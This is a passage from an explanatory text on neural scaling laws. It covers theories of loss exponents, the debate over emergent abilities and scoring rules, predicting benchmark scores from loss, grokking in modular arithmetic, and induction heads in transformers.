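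2. Within each cube, the model approximates the true answer with a flat surface, as many common networks do. If the true answer varies smoothly, the error is proportional to s².
3. For small errors, the extra loss is proportional to the square of the error, and therefore to s⁴.
4. Substituting for s makes the extra loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

If d is 10, halving the sides of the cubes takes 1,024 times as many parameters and cuts the extra loss to a sixteenth. Bahri and colleagues make a similar argument for data. With D training examples, the distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent is again inversely proportional to d. In both arguments, the exponent 4/d is a minimum, because a model can learn an unusually simple pattern faster.

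Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction by generating data with a "teacher" network, whose number of inputs they could choose, and training "student" networks to imitate it. The students' exponents were close to 4/d. The results for language gave much weaker support. An exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the dimension measured inside GPT-type models was at least 90. The exponent is still consistent with 4/d as a minimum, since 4/90 is about 0.044, but any larger exponent would be too. Bahri and colleagues found the relationship less clear for ordinary image datasets as well.

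The derivation explains why scaling laws can last so long. Each halving of s needs 2^d times as many parameters, so in high dimensions a modest improvement in resolution covers an enormous range of model sizes. The derivation also gives reasons the power law might stop. A model may run out of data and start to memorise its examples, or the loss may approach the floor set by the unpredictability of the text. Sharma and Kaplan also suggest that the data could be shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and thin in others. Small models would divide only the wide directions. Once the cubes became smaller than the pancake's thickness, larger models would have to divide the thin directions too, so d would rise and the exponent would fall. The theory therefore allows for a break, but nobody can predict where it would occur without knowing the pancake's thickness.

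### Exponents from the spectrum of the data

Bahri and colleagues also derive a power law for linear models, which multiply a fixed set of features by adjustable weights and add the results. The variation in these features can be divided into independent directions, as principal components divide the variation in test scores. Each direction's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for, and the spectrum is the list of these eigenvalues from largest to smallest.

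Suppose the eigenvalue in position i is i^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive constant. A model that has learned the P largest directions still makes errors in all the others, so its extra loss is roughly proportional to

Σ i^(−(1+a)), summed over i greater than P, which is approximately P^(−a)/a

The scaling law's exponent is therefore a, which researchers can read from the spectrum. If a is 0.5, learning four times as many directions halves the extra loss. Either the number of parameters or the number of training examples can limit P, so the theory predicts the same exponent for both. The theory also connects with the argument from dimension, because smooth patterns in higher-dimensional data generally have spectra that fall more slowly.

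The prediction worked well for linear models trained on images of handwritten digits, using features from networks with random weights. The two exponents in the refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula are also close enough that they may be equal. This is only a hint, because the derivation assumes fixed features and language models change theirs during training.

In this theory, the scaling law holds as long as the spectrum follows a power law. If the eigenvalues suddenly became much smaller after the ten-thousandth, the loss would drop faster than the trend once models had learned that many directions. The exponent also changes when one resource is far scarcer than the other. Bahri and colleagues argue that when a model has much more data than parameters, its loss approaches the best value for its size with an exponent of 1, whatever the data. They observed exponents close to 1 in several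 kinds of small network. A scaling law fitted when data are scarce therefore may not apply when data are plentiful.

### A prediction from the statistics of text

The most direct attempt to predict a language model's exponent comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their argument is that more training text lets a model make use of words further back:

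1. The correlation between tokens that are n places apart falls as n^(−β).
2. In a training text of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A model can detect only correlations stronger than this, so it can use tokens up to about P^(1/(2β)) places back.
3. A reader who knows the previous n tokens is less uncertain about the next one, and this uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^(−γ).
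4. Combining these, the extra loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, a model needs about 3.4 times as much text to look twice as far back, and looking that far back lowers the extra loss by about 20%. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on different amounts of each text and found exponents consistent with the predictions. The result is impressive, but the test is not completely independent of the models. Counting word sequences directly is impractical, so they estimated γ from how the loss of their best-trained models fell with longer contexts.

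The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. Their experiments also looked only a few tens of tokens back, whereas current models can handle more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations start to fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the exponent should change when models have enough data to look further back than that. Researchers could then predict the break from the text alone, before training a model large enough to show it.

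However, the loss can follow a power law even when the data do not. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks around a network of about 8,000 points joined by random links. These data contain no power laws, yet a power law still fitted the losses much better than an exponential curve. Other theories start from different patterns. Debowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives neural scaling from the way a few words are very common and most are rare. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, combines the argument from dimension with one in which models learn many separate skills, and shows how the exponent can change as one or the other dominates. Brill has tested this only on artificial data.

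Several mechanisms can produce a power law, just as several can produce the general factor in test scores. A close fit to a power law is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism at work, or to tell which limits apply, since the mechanisms have different limits.

### Why Moore's law is a different kind of claim

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years, and chips kept roughly to that pace for decades. Moore's "law" is a time trend, and it cannot pass Woodward's test as a scaling law can, because nobody can run an experiment that changes only the date.

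The number of components on a chip grew because engineers made a long series of inventions that cost more and more, not because time passed. The trend looked steady only because the effort behind it kept growing. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of components had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

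Forecasts of AI ability by date depend on effort in the same way. Suppose the extra loss falls as C^(−b), where C is training compute, and developers multiply their compute by r every year. After t years, the extra loss is r^(−bt) times its starting value. The refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a b of about 0.18. Under that same scaling law, the extra loss falls by 22% a year if compute grows fourfold each year, but by only 7% if compute grows by half. Thousands of controlled training runs could determine b very precisely without giving any information about r, which depends on investors, chip factories and electricity supplies.

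A time trend needs its own evidence, and Moore's law had some. It outlasted several methods of making chips because companies planned around it and looked for a new method whenever an old one approached its limits. A forecaster in 1990 would have done better to trust the trend than any law about the chips of that year. But that record is evidence of the chip industry's willingness to keep spending and its success at inventing. Whether AI developers will keep spending and inventing has to be judged separately from how well their loss curves fit.

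## How smooth average loss can hide jumps in single skills

Someone who knew the exact loss of next year's model would still not know what it could do, because loss is an average over all the text in a test, and very different changes can move the average by the same amount. A drop of 0.01 could mean that loss fell by 0.01 on every token. It could also mean that the model learned to do something new, which lowered the loss by 5 on one token in 500 and left the rest unchanged.

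### Skills that a model either has or lacks

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain scaling laws as the result of sudden changes. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a single fact or the procedure for continuing a sequence of numbers, and that a model has either learned a piece or not. The model learns the most useful pieces first, meaning those needed most often in text. The share of tokens that need the kth piece is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

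A power law follows if every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. A model that has learned the first n skills gets no reduction on tokens that need later ones, so its extra loss is roughly proportional to n^(−α), by the same sum that Bahri and colleagues used for directions in the data. The loss falls in steps, but they are tiny. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for one family of language models. With that value, a model that already has 10,000 skills lowers its extra loss by only one part in 120,000 when it learns the next, so a graph of the loss looks smooth.

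The theory needs two more assumptions to connect the number of skills, n, to model size and data. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the exponent for size is α. If a model needs to see a fixed number of examples of each skill, a skill that is half as common takes twice as much text to learn. The number of skills then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). Counting how often a skill is needed in the training text could therefore let researchers estimate when models will learn it.

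Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. They gave small networks a string of 100 binary digits and a label for one of 500 tasks. Each task had its own three digits, and the network had to say whether their sum was odd or even. The most common task came up far more often than the rarest, following a power law with α = 0.4. On any one task, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly, but the average loss over all 500 tasks fell smoothly, with roughly the exponents the theory predicts.

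This proves that a smooth average can be made up of sudden changes. It isn't evidence that language models learn this way, because the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

### Looking for the steps in language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models from Pythia, a family of freely available language models, on each of about ten million tokens of real text. The average loss followed a power law for the six smaller models, but the largest did not fit the trend. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes.

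The theory can explain gradual improvement if most tokens depend on many skills, which models acquire at different sizes. But this makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth. They also had only one run of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

They then tried to identify the individual skills. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated how training on each token would change the model's parameters. Tokens that would change the parameters in similar ways probably use the same part of the model, so the researchers grouped them together. Many groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numbered sequence, though the numbers differed.

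If the groups are skills, their sizes should fall with their rank as a power law with slope −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they call the result roughly compatible with the theory. But the test was very weak, because almost any scaling law that researchers have measured for language would have passed it. Slopes within 0.2 of −1.24 correspond to values of α from 0.04 to 0.44. A model ten times larger would have 9% less extra loss at the lowest value and 64% less at the highest.

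The theory's predicted link between the exponents for size and data is easier to check, but less accurate. For Hoffmann and colleagues' published size exponent of 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to their 0.28. But the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a size exponent of 0.348, for which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26, while the refitted data exponent is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model in which networks learn skills one after another, so the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time and the two exponents are equal. Equal exponents match the refit better, though the Domino model makes wrong predictions in other cases.

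The theory also treats skills as independent, which they probably aren't. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The paper also cites more direct support for hidden steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) divided a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had obscured. So the general idea that an average conceals sudden gains has better support than the formula does. Researchers still use the formula. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adapts it to training that repeats a limited collection of text, where a bigger model helps only to the extent that the text contains skills the model hasn't yet learned.

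### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Before anyone had a theory of hidden skills, researchers noticed that some benchmark scores stayed near chance for a long time and then rose. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

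In one test of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. Some methods also began to work only with enough training compute. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a maths problem did not help until training reached about 10^23 operations.

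When scores stay flat as models grow, the method can seem to have reached its limit even though a larger model would do better. This happened with Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance.

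Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. Many of the tasks gave a point only for a completely correct answer, which could hide gradual progress. When they measured loss on six of the tasks instead, it improved even among small models whose scores were stuck near chance. They still thought the scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, in part because jumps also appeared on many multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answers to get partly right.

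### The scoring rule as the cause

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a quantitative argument. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Wholly correct answers |
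|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 82% |

As accuracy per token rises, the number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, while the share of answers with every token right stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes this rise look even more sudden, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

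Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models of the GPT-3 family by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into steady improvement. When they still required the whole answer to be correct but asked many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also deliberately made gradually improving image classifiers appear to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

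They then went back to the cases that Wei labelled as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of them used either exact match or multiple choice scoring. That is suggestive, but the percentage would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those rules.

The explanation is also less complete for multiple choice. A model gets a question right when it gives the correct option the highest probability, so the score on one question flips from 0 to 1. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and the average jumps only if many of them flip at about the same model size. That could happen because all the questions depend on one steadily improving skill, or because the models changed suddenly, and we can't tell which from the scoring rule alone.

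The paper concludes that some claimed emergent abilities are not real, but it does not rule out that language models could have others. Schaeffer put it more strongly to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, saying, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's experiments support its more cautious claim. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and later experiments have supported their view.

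### Scores that stay flat until the loss is low enough

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported the strongest of those experiments in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted the models' scores on 12 benchmarks against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

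To test whether the scoring rule caused the jumps, Du and colleagues rescored two of the four benchmarks by the probability the model gave the correct option. This score can rise by even tiny amounts, but it also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the smooth scores that Schaeffer and colleagues used to make jumps disappear. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose a question has four options, each equally likely to be correct. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model's answers depend on the question. A smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore hide that ability starts to improve only below 0.75. Du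 and colleagues think only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, though they had to assume how the scores were normalised.

In their results, the slope changes at a loss of 2.2, but the score then rises gradually from 25% rather than jumping. The agreement between the four thresholds is also less remarkable than it sounds, because one of the benchmarks is a Chinese translation of another, and the other two are broad exams of the same kind, one in English and one in Chinese. The researchers tried smooth scores only on the two exams.

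The result still poses a problem for extrapolation. Someone with only models whose losses were above 2.2 would have seen a flat line at 25%. A scaling law could have predicted when the loss would reach 2.2, but nothing on the graph would have suggested that 2.2 mattered. Forecasters also can't reuse that threshold for other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues suspect that whether a task has a threshold depends on its difficulty, since a reading test in the same multiple-choice format as the exams improved from the start. They add that larger models may or may not bring new thresholds.

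Other jumps remain when the score is changed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and transcription from the phonetic alphabet among the tasks on which performance still jumps under the scores Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. Its models were small, so it is better evidence that such changes can happen than that they are common in large models.

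### Luck between training runs

Most of these graphs show one model at each size, because training a second copy of a large model costs as much as training the first. Two copies can turn out differently because each starts from different random parameters. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes results from models of the same size that fall into two separate clusters, with some runs learning a task and others failing.

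Suppose that a run that learns a task scores 90% and one that doesn't scores 25%. If larger models are more likely to learn it, the scores might look like this:

| Model | Chance of learning the task | Average over many runs | Score of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 38% | 25% or 90% |
| Medium | 50% | 57.5% | 25% or 90% |
| Large | 80% | 77% | 25% or 90% |

The average rises smoothly, but no single model scores near 57.5%. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably see a jump, but the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck. A larger model could fail at something a smaller one had learned.

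In this example, the sudden change is real for each model, but it does not happen at a critical size. A forecaster can predict the chance that the next model will have the ability, but not whether it will. Averaging over training runs would smooth the curve without making any one model easier to predict, and a company that trains a single very large model sees only one outcome.

### When only a perfect answer counts

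Even where the scoring rule fully explains a jump, the strict score may be the one that matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account or nowhere. A customer whose assistant gets 90% of digits right would find it useless for ten-digit numbers, since about two transfers in three would fail. At 98%, four in five would succeed, and at 99.9%, 99 in 100. Gradual gains in per-digit accuracy can therefore produce a jump in usefulness. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that choosing a score partly means deciding what counts as mastering a task. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that the best score may depend on what people want.

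The strict score and the smooth one work best together. If the smooth score follows a steady trend, a forecaster who knows how many steps have to go right can predict the sudden rise in perfect answers. Half of all ten-token answers will be correct when accuracy per token reaches 93.3%. For a job with 100 steps, accuracy per step has to reach 99.3%. A model that gets 98% of steps right would finish such a job 13% of the time, while one that gets 99.8% right would finish it 82% of the time. Longer jobs therefore show the same sharp rise, but at a higher accuracy per step.

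This calculation's weak point is its assumption that mistakes are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say the assumption is false, though it reproduces the general shape of their results. If mistakes were independent, a model with 80% accuracy per token would get 11% of ten-token answers wholly right. It would get 80% right if all its mistakes fell in the same fifth of the answers, and none right if it made exactly two mistakes in every answer. Forecasters therefore need to know how mistakes cluster, which the average loss does not show.

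### Predicting task scores from loss

Developers would like to predict benchmark scores in two stages, first predicting the loss from a scaling law and then the score from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often the second stage works. They went through 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of several sizes on several collections of text. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, the score followed a straight line once the researchers had applied a simple transformation to the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds:

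| Pattern | What happens to the score as models improve |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-curve, with a steep rise that is hard to extrapolate |

Only the breakthrough tasks resemble emergent abilities, so the result does not mean that 61% of abilities appear suddenly. Gadre and colleagues had fitted a power law to the error averaged over many tasks. As with loss, the average was easier to predict than the error on most individual tasks.

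The 39% could also change with the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared the study with a second one that used some of the same training text and tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. The two studies used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some irregular patterns may therefore come from the experiment and would disappear with better methods, as Lourie and colleagues suggest.

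The text used to measure loss matters as well. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web pages seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. The order reversed when the researchers plotted the same scores against loss on computer code instead.

Hu and colleagues think much of the difficulty in predicting single skills from loss comes from averaging. Two models can have the same mean loss but differ in which tokens they predict well. The mean is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts easy tokens. In Michaud and colleagues' measurements, most tokens had a loss close to zero, and a minority with very high losses accounted for most of the average. In 2026, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a model's benchmark scores from its earlier scores and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 individual tokens.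 The network learned from 144 training runs, each with 66 tasks. Given the scores from the first fifth of a new run, it predicted the rest.

Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. S-curves fitted to the average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss. The size of the gain varied widely between benchmarks. These are the average errors in percentage points:

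| Benchmark | Guessing the task's usual score | S-curve from average loss | Network with past scores only | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

On MMLU, where Du and colleagues found a threshold, the S-curve was hardly better than guessing the usual score. Token probabilities also added little to what the network could predict from past scores. They helped much more on HellaSwag, where Du and colleagues had found steady improvement. The method may therefore be weakest on tasks with thresholds, where forecasters most need help.

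Guessing the usual score was off by only four to seven points on these three benchmarks, which also makes an error of two points less impressive than it sounds. The network predicted which of two models would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the S-curves and 50% for a coin toss. Its uncertainty estimates were fairly well calibrated, since its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. But it forecasts the rest of a training run that has already begun. Predicting what a model 100 times larger will be able to do, before anyone trains it, is much harder.

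### What a smooth curve can rule out

A smooth loss curve is some evidence against sudden changes in very common skills. Suppose that learning a skill saves 2 units of loss on every token that needs it, and that researchers can measure the average loss to within 0.001. They would then notice if a model suddenly learned a skill needed for more than one token in 2,000. Continuing a repeated phrase is probably that common, and small models do learn the mechanism for it, called an induction head, quite abruptly. But if only one token in a million needs a skill, learning it lowers the average by 0.000002, which is too little to measure. Smooth loss is therefore no evidence of smooth progress in skills that are rare in ordinary text, which include many of the abilities forecasters care about, such as finding a flaw in security software.

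A jump in a score doesn't establish a jump in the model either, for the reasons Schaeffer and colleagues gave. To establish a real jump, researchers would need to see it with a score that gives partial credit and accounts for guessing, in several runs at each model size, and with sizes close enough together to rule out a steep but gradual rise. Du and colleagues met the first condition for two exams and found a break. Few experiments on large models have met all three, mainly because repeated runs are expensive, so nobody knows what share of the reported jumps is real.

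## Sudden changes during training

Small networks take so little compute to train that researchers can train them hundreds of times, saving copies throughout training to see what changes inside. In several cases, a network has switched fairly quickly from one way of solving a task to another. Researchers call this a phase change or, borrowing a term from physics, a phase transition.

### Phase transitions in physics

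To study a phase transition, physicists vary one quantity, the control variable, and measure another, the order parameter, which differs between phases. When water boils at normal pressure, the control variable is temperature and the order parameter is density, which jumps to a much lower value at 100°C. In iron, the order parameter is magnetisation, which falls continuously to zero as the metal warms to about 770°C, where its slope changes abruptly.

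Such changes are perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Suppose that n molecules must all be in state A or all in state B, and that the control variable x measures how strongly each molecule favours B. The probability that the system is in B is

1/(1 + e^(−nx))

With 10 molecules, this probability rises from 10% to 90% as x increases by 0.44. With 1,000 molecules, an increase of 0.0044 is enough. A gram of water has about 3 × 10^22 molecules, so the change happens over a range too narrow for any thermometer to measure.

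*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes several ways in which jumps in language models' abilities differ from phase changes in water. Temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" on a graph of language models combines billions of parameters with a huge, varied collection of text. Training adjusts each parameter individually, while water molecules are interchangeable. A jump in accuracy also doesn't show that the network has reorganised internally. A computer program may fail until someone adds its last loop and then work perfectly, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence.

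*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* takes the opposite view, arguing that abilities arise from cooperation among many simple units, as physical phases do. The disagreement is partly about what to call "emergent", which matters less to a forecaster than whether the change is quick and comes with any warning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* relays another caution from physicists, that much of their theory describes systems in equilibrium, while a network in training is far from it.

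In some simplified models of learning, the physics of phase transitions carries over exactly. *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) analyses a learner that must find one informative item among many random ones. In the limit of a large system, the learner's equations match those of a physical model of disordered matter that has a true freezing transition. In one phase the learner puts all its weight on the informative item, and in the other it fails to single that item out.

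In real networks, the control variable can be the amount of training, the amount of data or the model's size, and the order parameter can be accuracy. The large-system limit is harder to apply. It implies that the change should get sharper as the network grows, and testing this requires networks of different sizes.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 5 is 3 on a 12-hour dial. One network was trained on half the table for division modulo 97, with every number presented as a meaningless symbol. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved little until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. The researchers called this late success grokking.

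Their graph has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the rise look more sudden than it was. On a linear axis, the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps would take up nine tenths of the graph's width.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On one task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to success by 40% to 50%. Removing five points would therefore make that time five to eight times as long. With much larger shares of the table, accuracy on training and new examples rose closer together.

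Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They studied a one-layer transformer that had seen 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. It adds a and b by turning them into angles:

1. It represents a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency, and does the same for b.
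2. It combines these values, using standard trigonometric identities, to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. For example, if c is wrong by 8, the score at frequency 14 is 0.998, almost the maximum of 1. At frequency 35 it is −0.99, so adding the scores rules the answer out. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance, whereas removing everything else slightly improved its performance.

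This let the researchers follow the circular method during training with two internal measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything but the five frequencies from its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples after removing only those five. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Stage | Epochs | Loss on new examples | Internal measures |
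|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Restricted loss starts to fall, and excluded loss rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling, and the parameters shrink sharply |

The network was therefore building the general method for about 8,000 epochs while its test results hardly changed. The cause appears to be weight decay, a common setting that pushes all parameters towards zero during training. The circular method needs smaller parameters than memorised answers, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards it. Test performance improves sharply only once the memorised answers have mostly gone. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar three-stage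 account, in which weight decay removes the frequencies that the network doesn't need.

A sudden improvement does not require a sudden change in any one part of the network, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out. In a simple network that multiplies two adjustable weights, the strength s with which it has learned a pattern can follow the equation

ds/dt = 2s(a − s)

where a is the full strength. Growth is slow at first because each weight grows in proportion to the other and both start out tiny. If a is 1 and s starts at one millionth, s takes 5.8 units of time to reach 10% and only 2.2 more to reach 90%. The equation is smooth throughout.

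The internal measures for grokking are of limited use as a warning. Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by examining the finished network, and they acknowledge that they could not predict when the change would happen. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the best measure also varies with the task, with one working well for modular addition and another for multiplication. Researchers have since proposed more general warning signs. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of such measures, cites several, including some based on the shape of the loss around the network's current parameters.

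Grokking is also less pronounced outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was fairly weak and needed an unusual set-up. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times, which makes a long period of pure memorisation less likely.

### Induction heads

The best-studied phase change in language models concerns copying. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads together continue a repeated phrase. Suppose that "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a story and the model has just read "Mrs" again:

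1. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, matches the new "Mrs" to that record and raises the probability of "Dursley".

The second head needs the first one's output, so an ordinary transformer with only one layer cannot form this circuit.

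Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. This difference was less than 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability given to the correct token is 49% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. The one-layer model didn't form them, and its use of context improved little.

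The average loss showed a bump at this point, the only one in training, because so many tokens in ordinary text continue an earlier pattern. Some predictions got worse. For example, after "Mrs Dursley" had appeared twice in a text, the model became less likely to predict the first "Mrs Potter".

Two experiments tested whether induction heads cause the improvement. In one, the researchers changed the design so that each head could use information about the previous token directly. One-layer models then learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. In the other, they disabled individual heads in small models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all the benefit of context disappeared without the induction heads. For large models, the evidence that induction heads provide most of the benefit is only correlational.

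Most of these models had trained on the same text in the same order, which might explain why they changed at the same time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the training set-up and found a formula for the number of updates before the heads appear:

updates = 574,000/(B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of passages the model processes before each update to its parameters, and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the heads should appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages of the same length, they should appear after about 780 updates, or 410 million tokens. The predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed timings, and repeated runs with different random starts gave similar results. Developers can therefore predict at least one sudden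 change quite well from settings they choose before training.

Induction heads also need enough repetition in the training text to form. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. When recurrences made up 10% of the text, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time.

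Learning a simpler method first can delay a sudden change. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depended on the one before it. The models first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted whichever symbols were common in the sequence, and finally switched rapidly to using pairs of symbols. The middle stage seems to have delayed the last one.

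### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a general reason for such switches. It describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of a network's parameters at once and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the data. Similar settings form a region, and the weight of a region depends on its fit and its size:

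1. After n examples, a setting with average loss L has a weight proportional to e^(−nL), so the weight of a poor fit shrinks exponentially.
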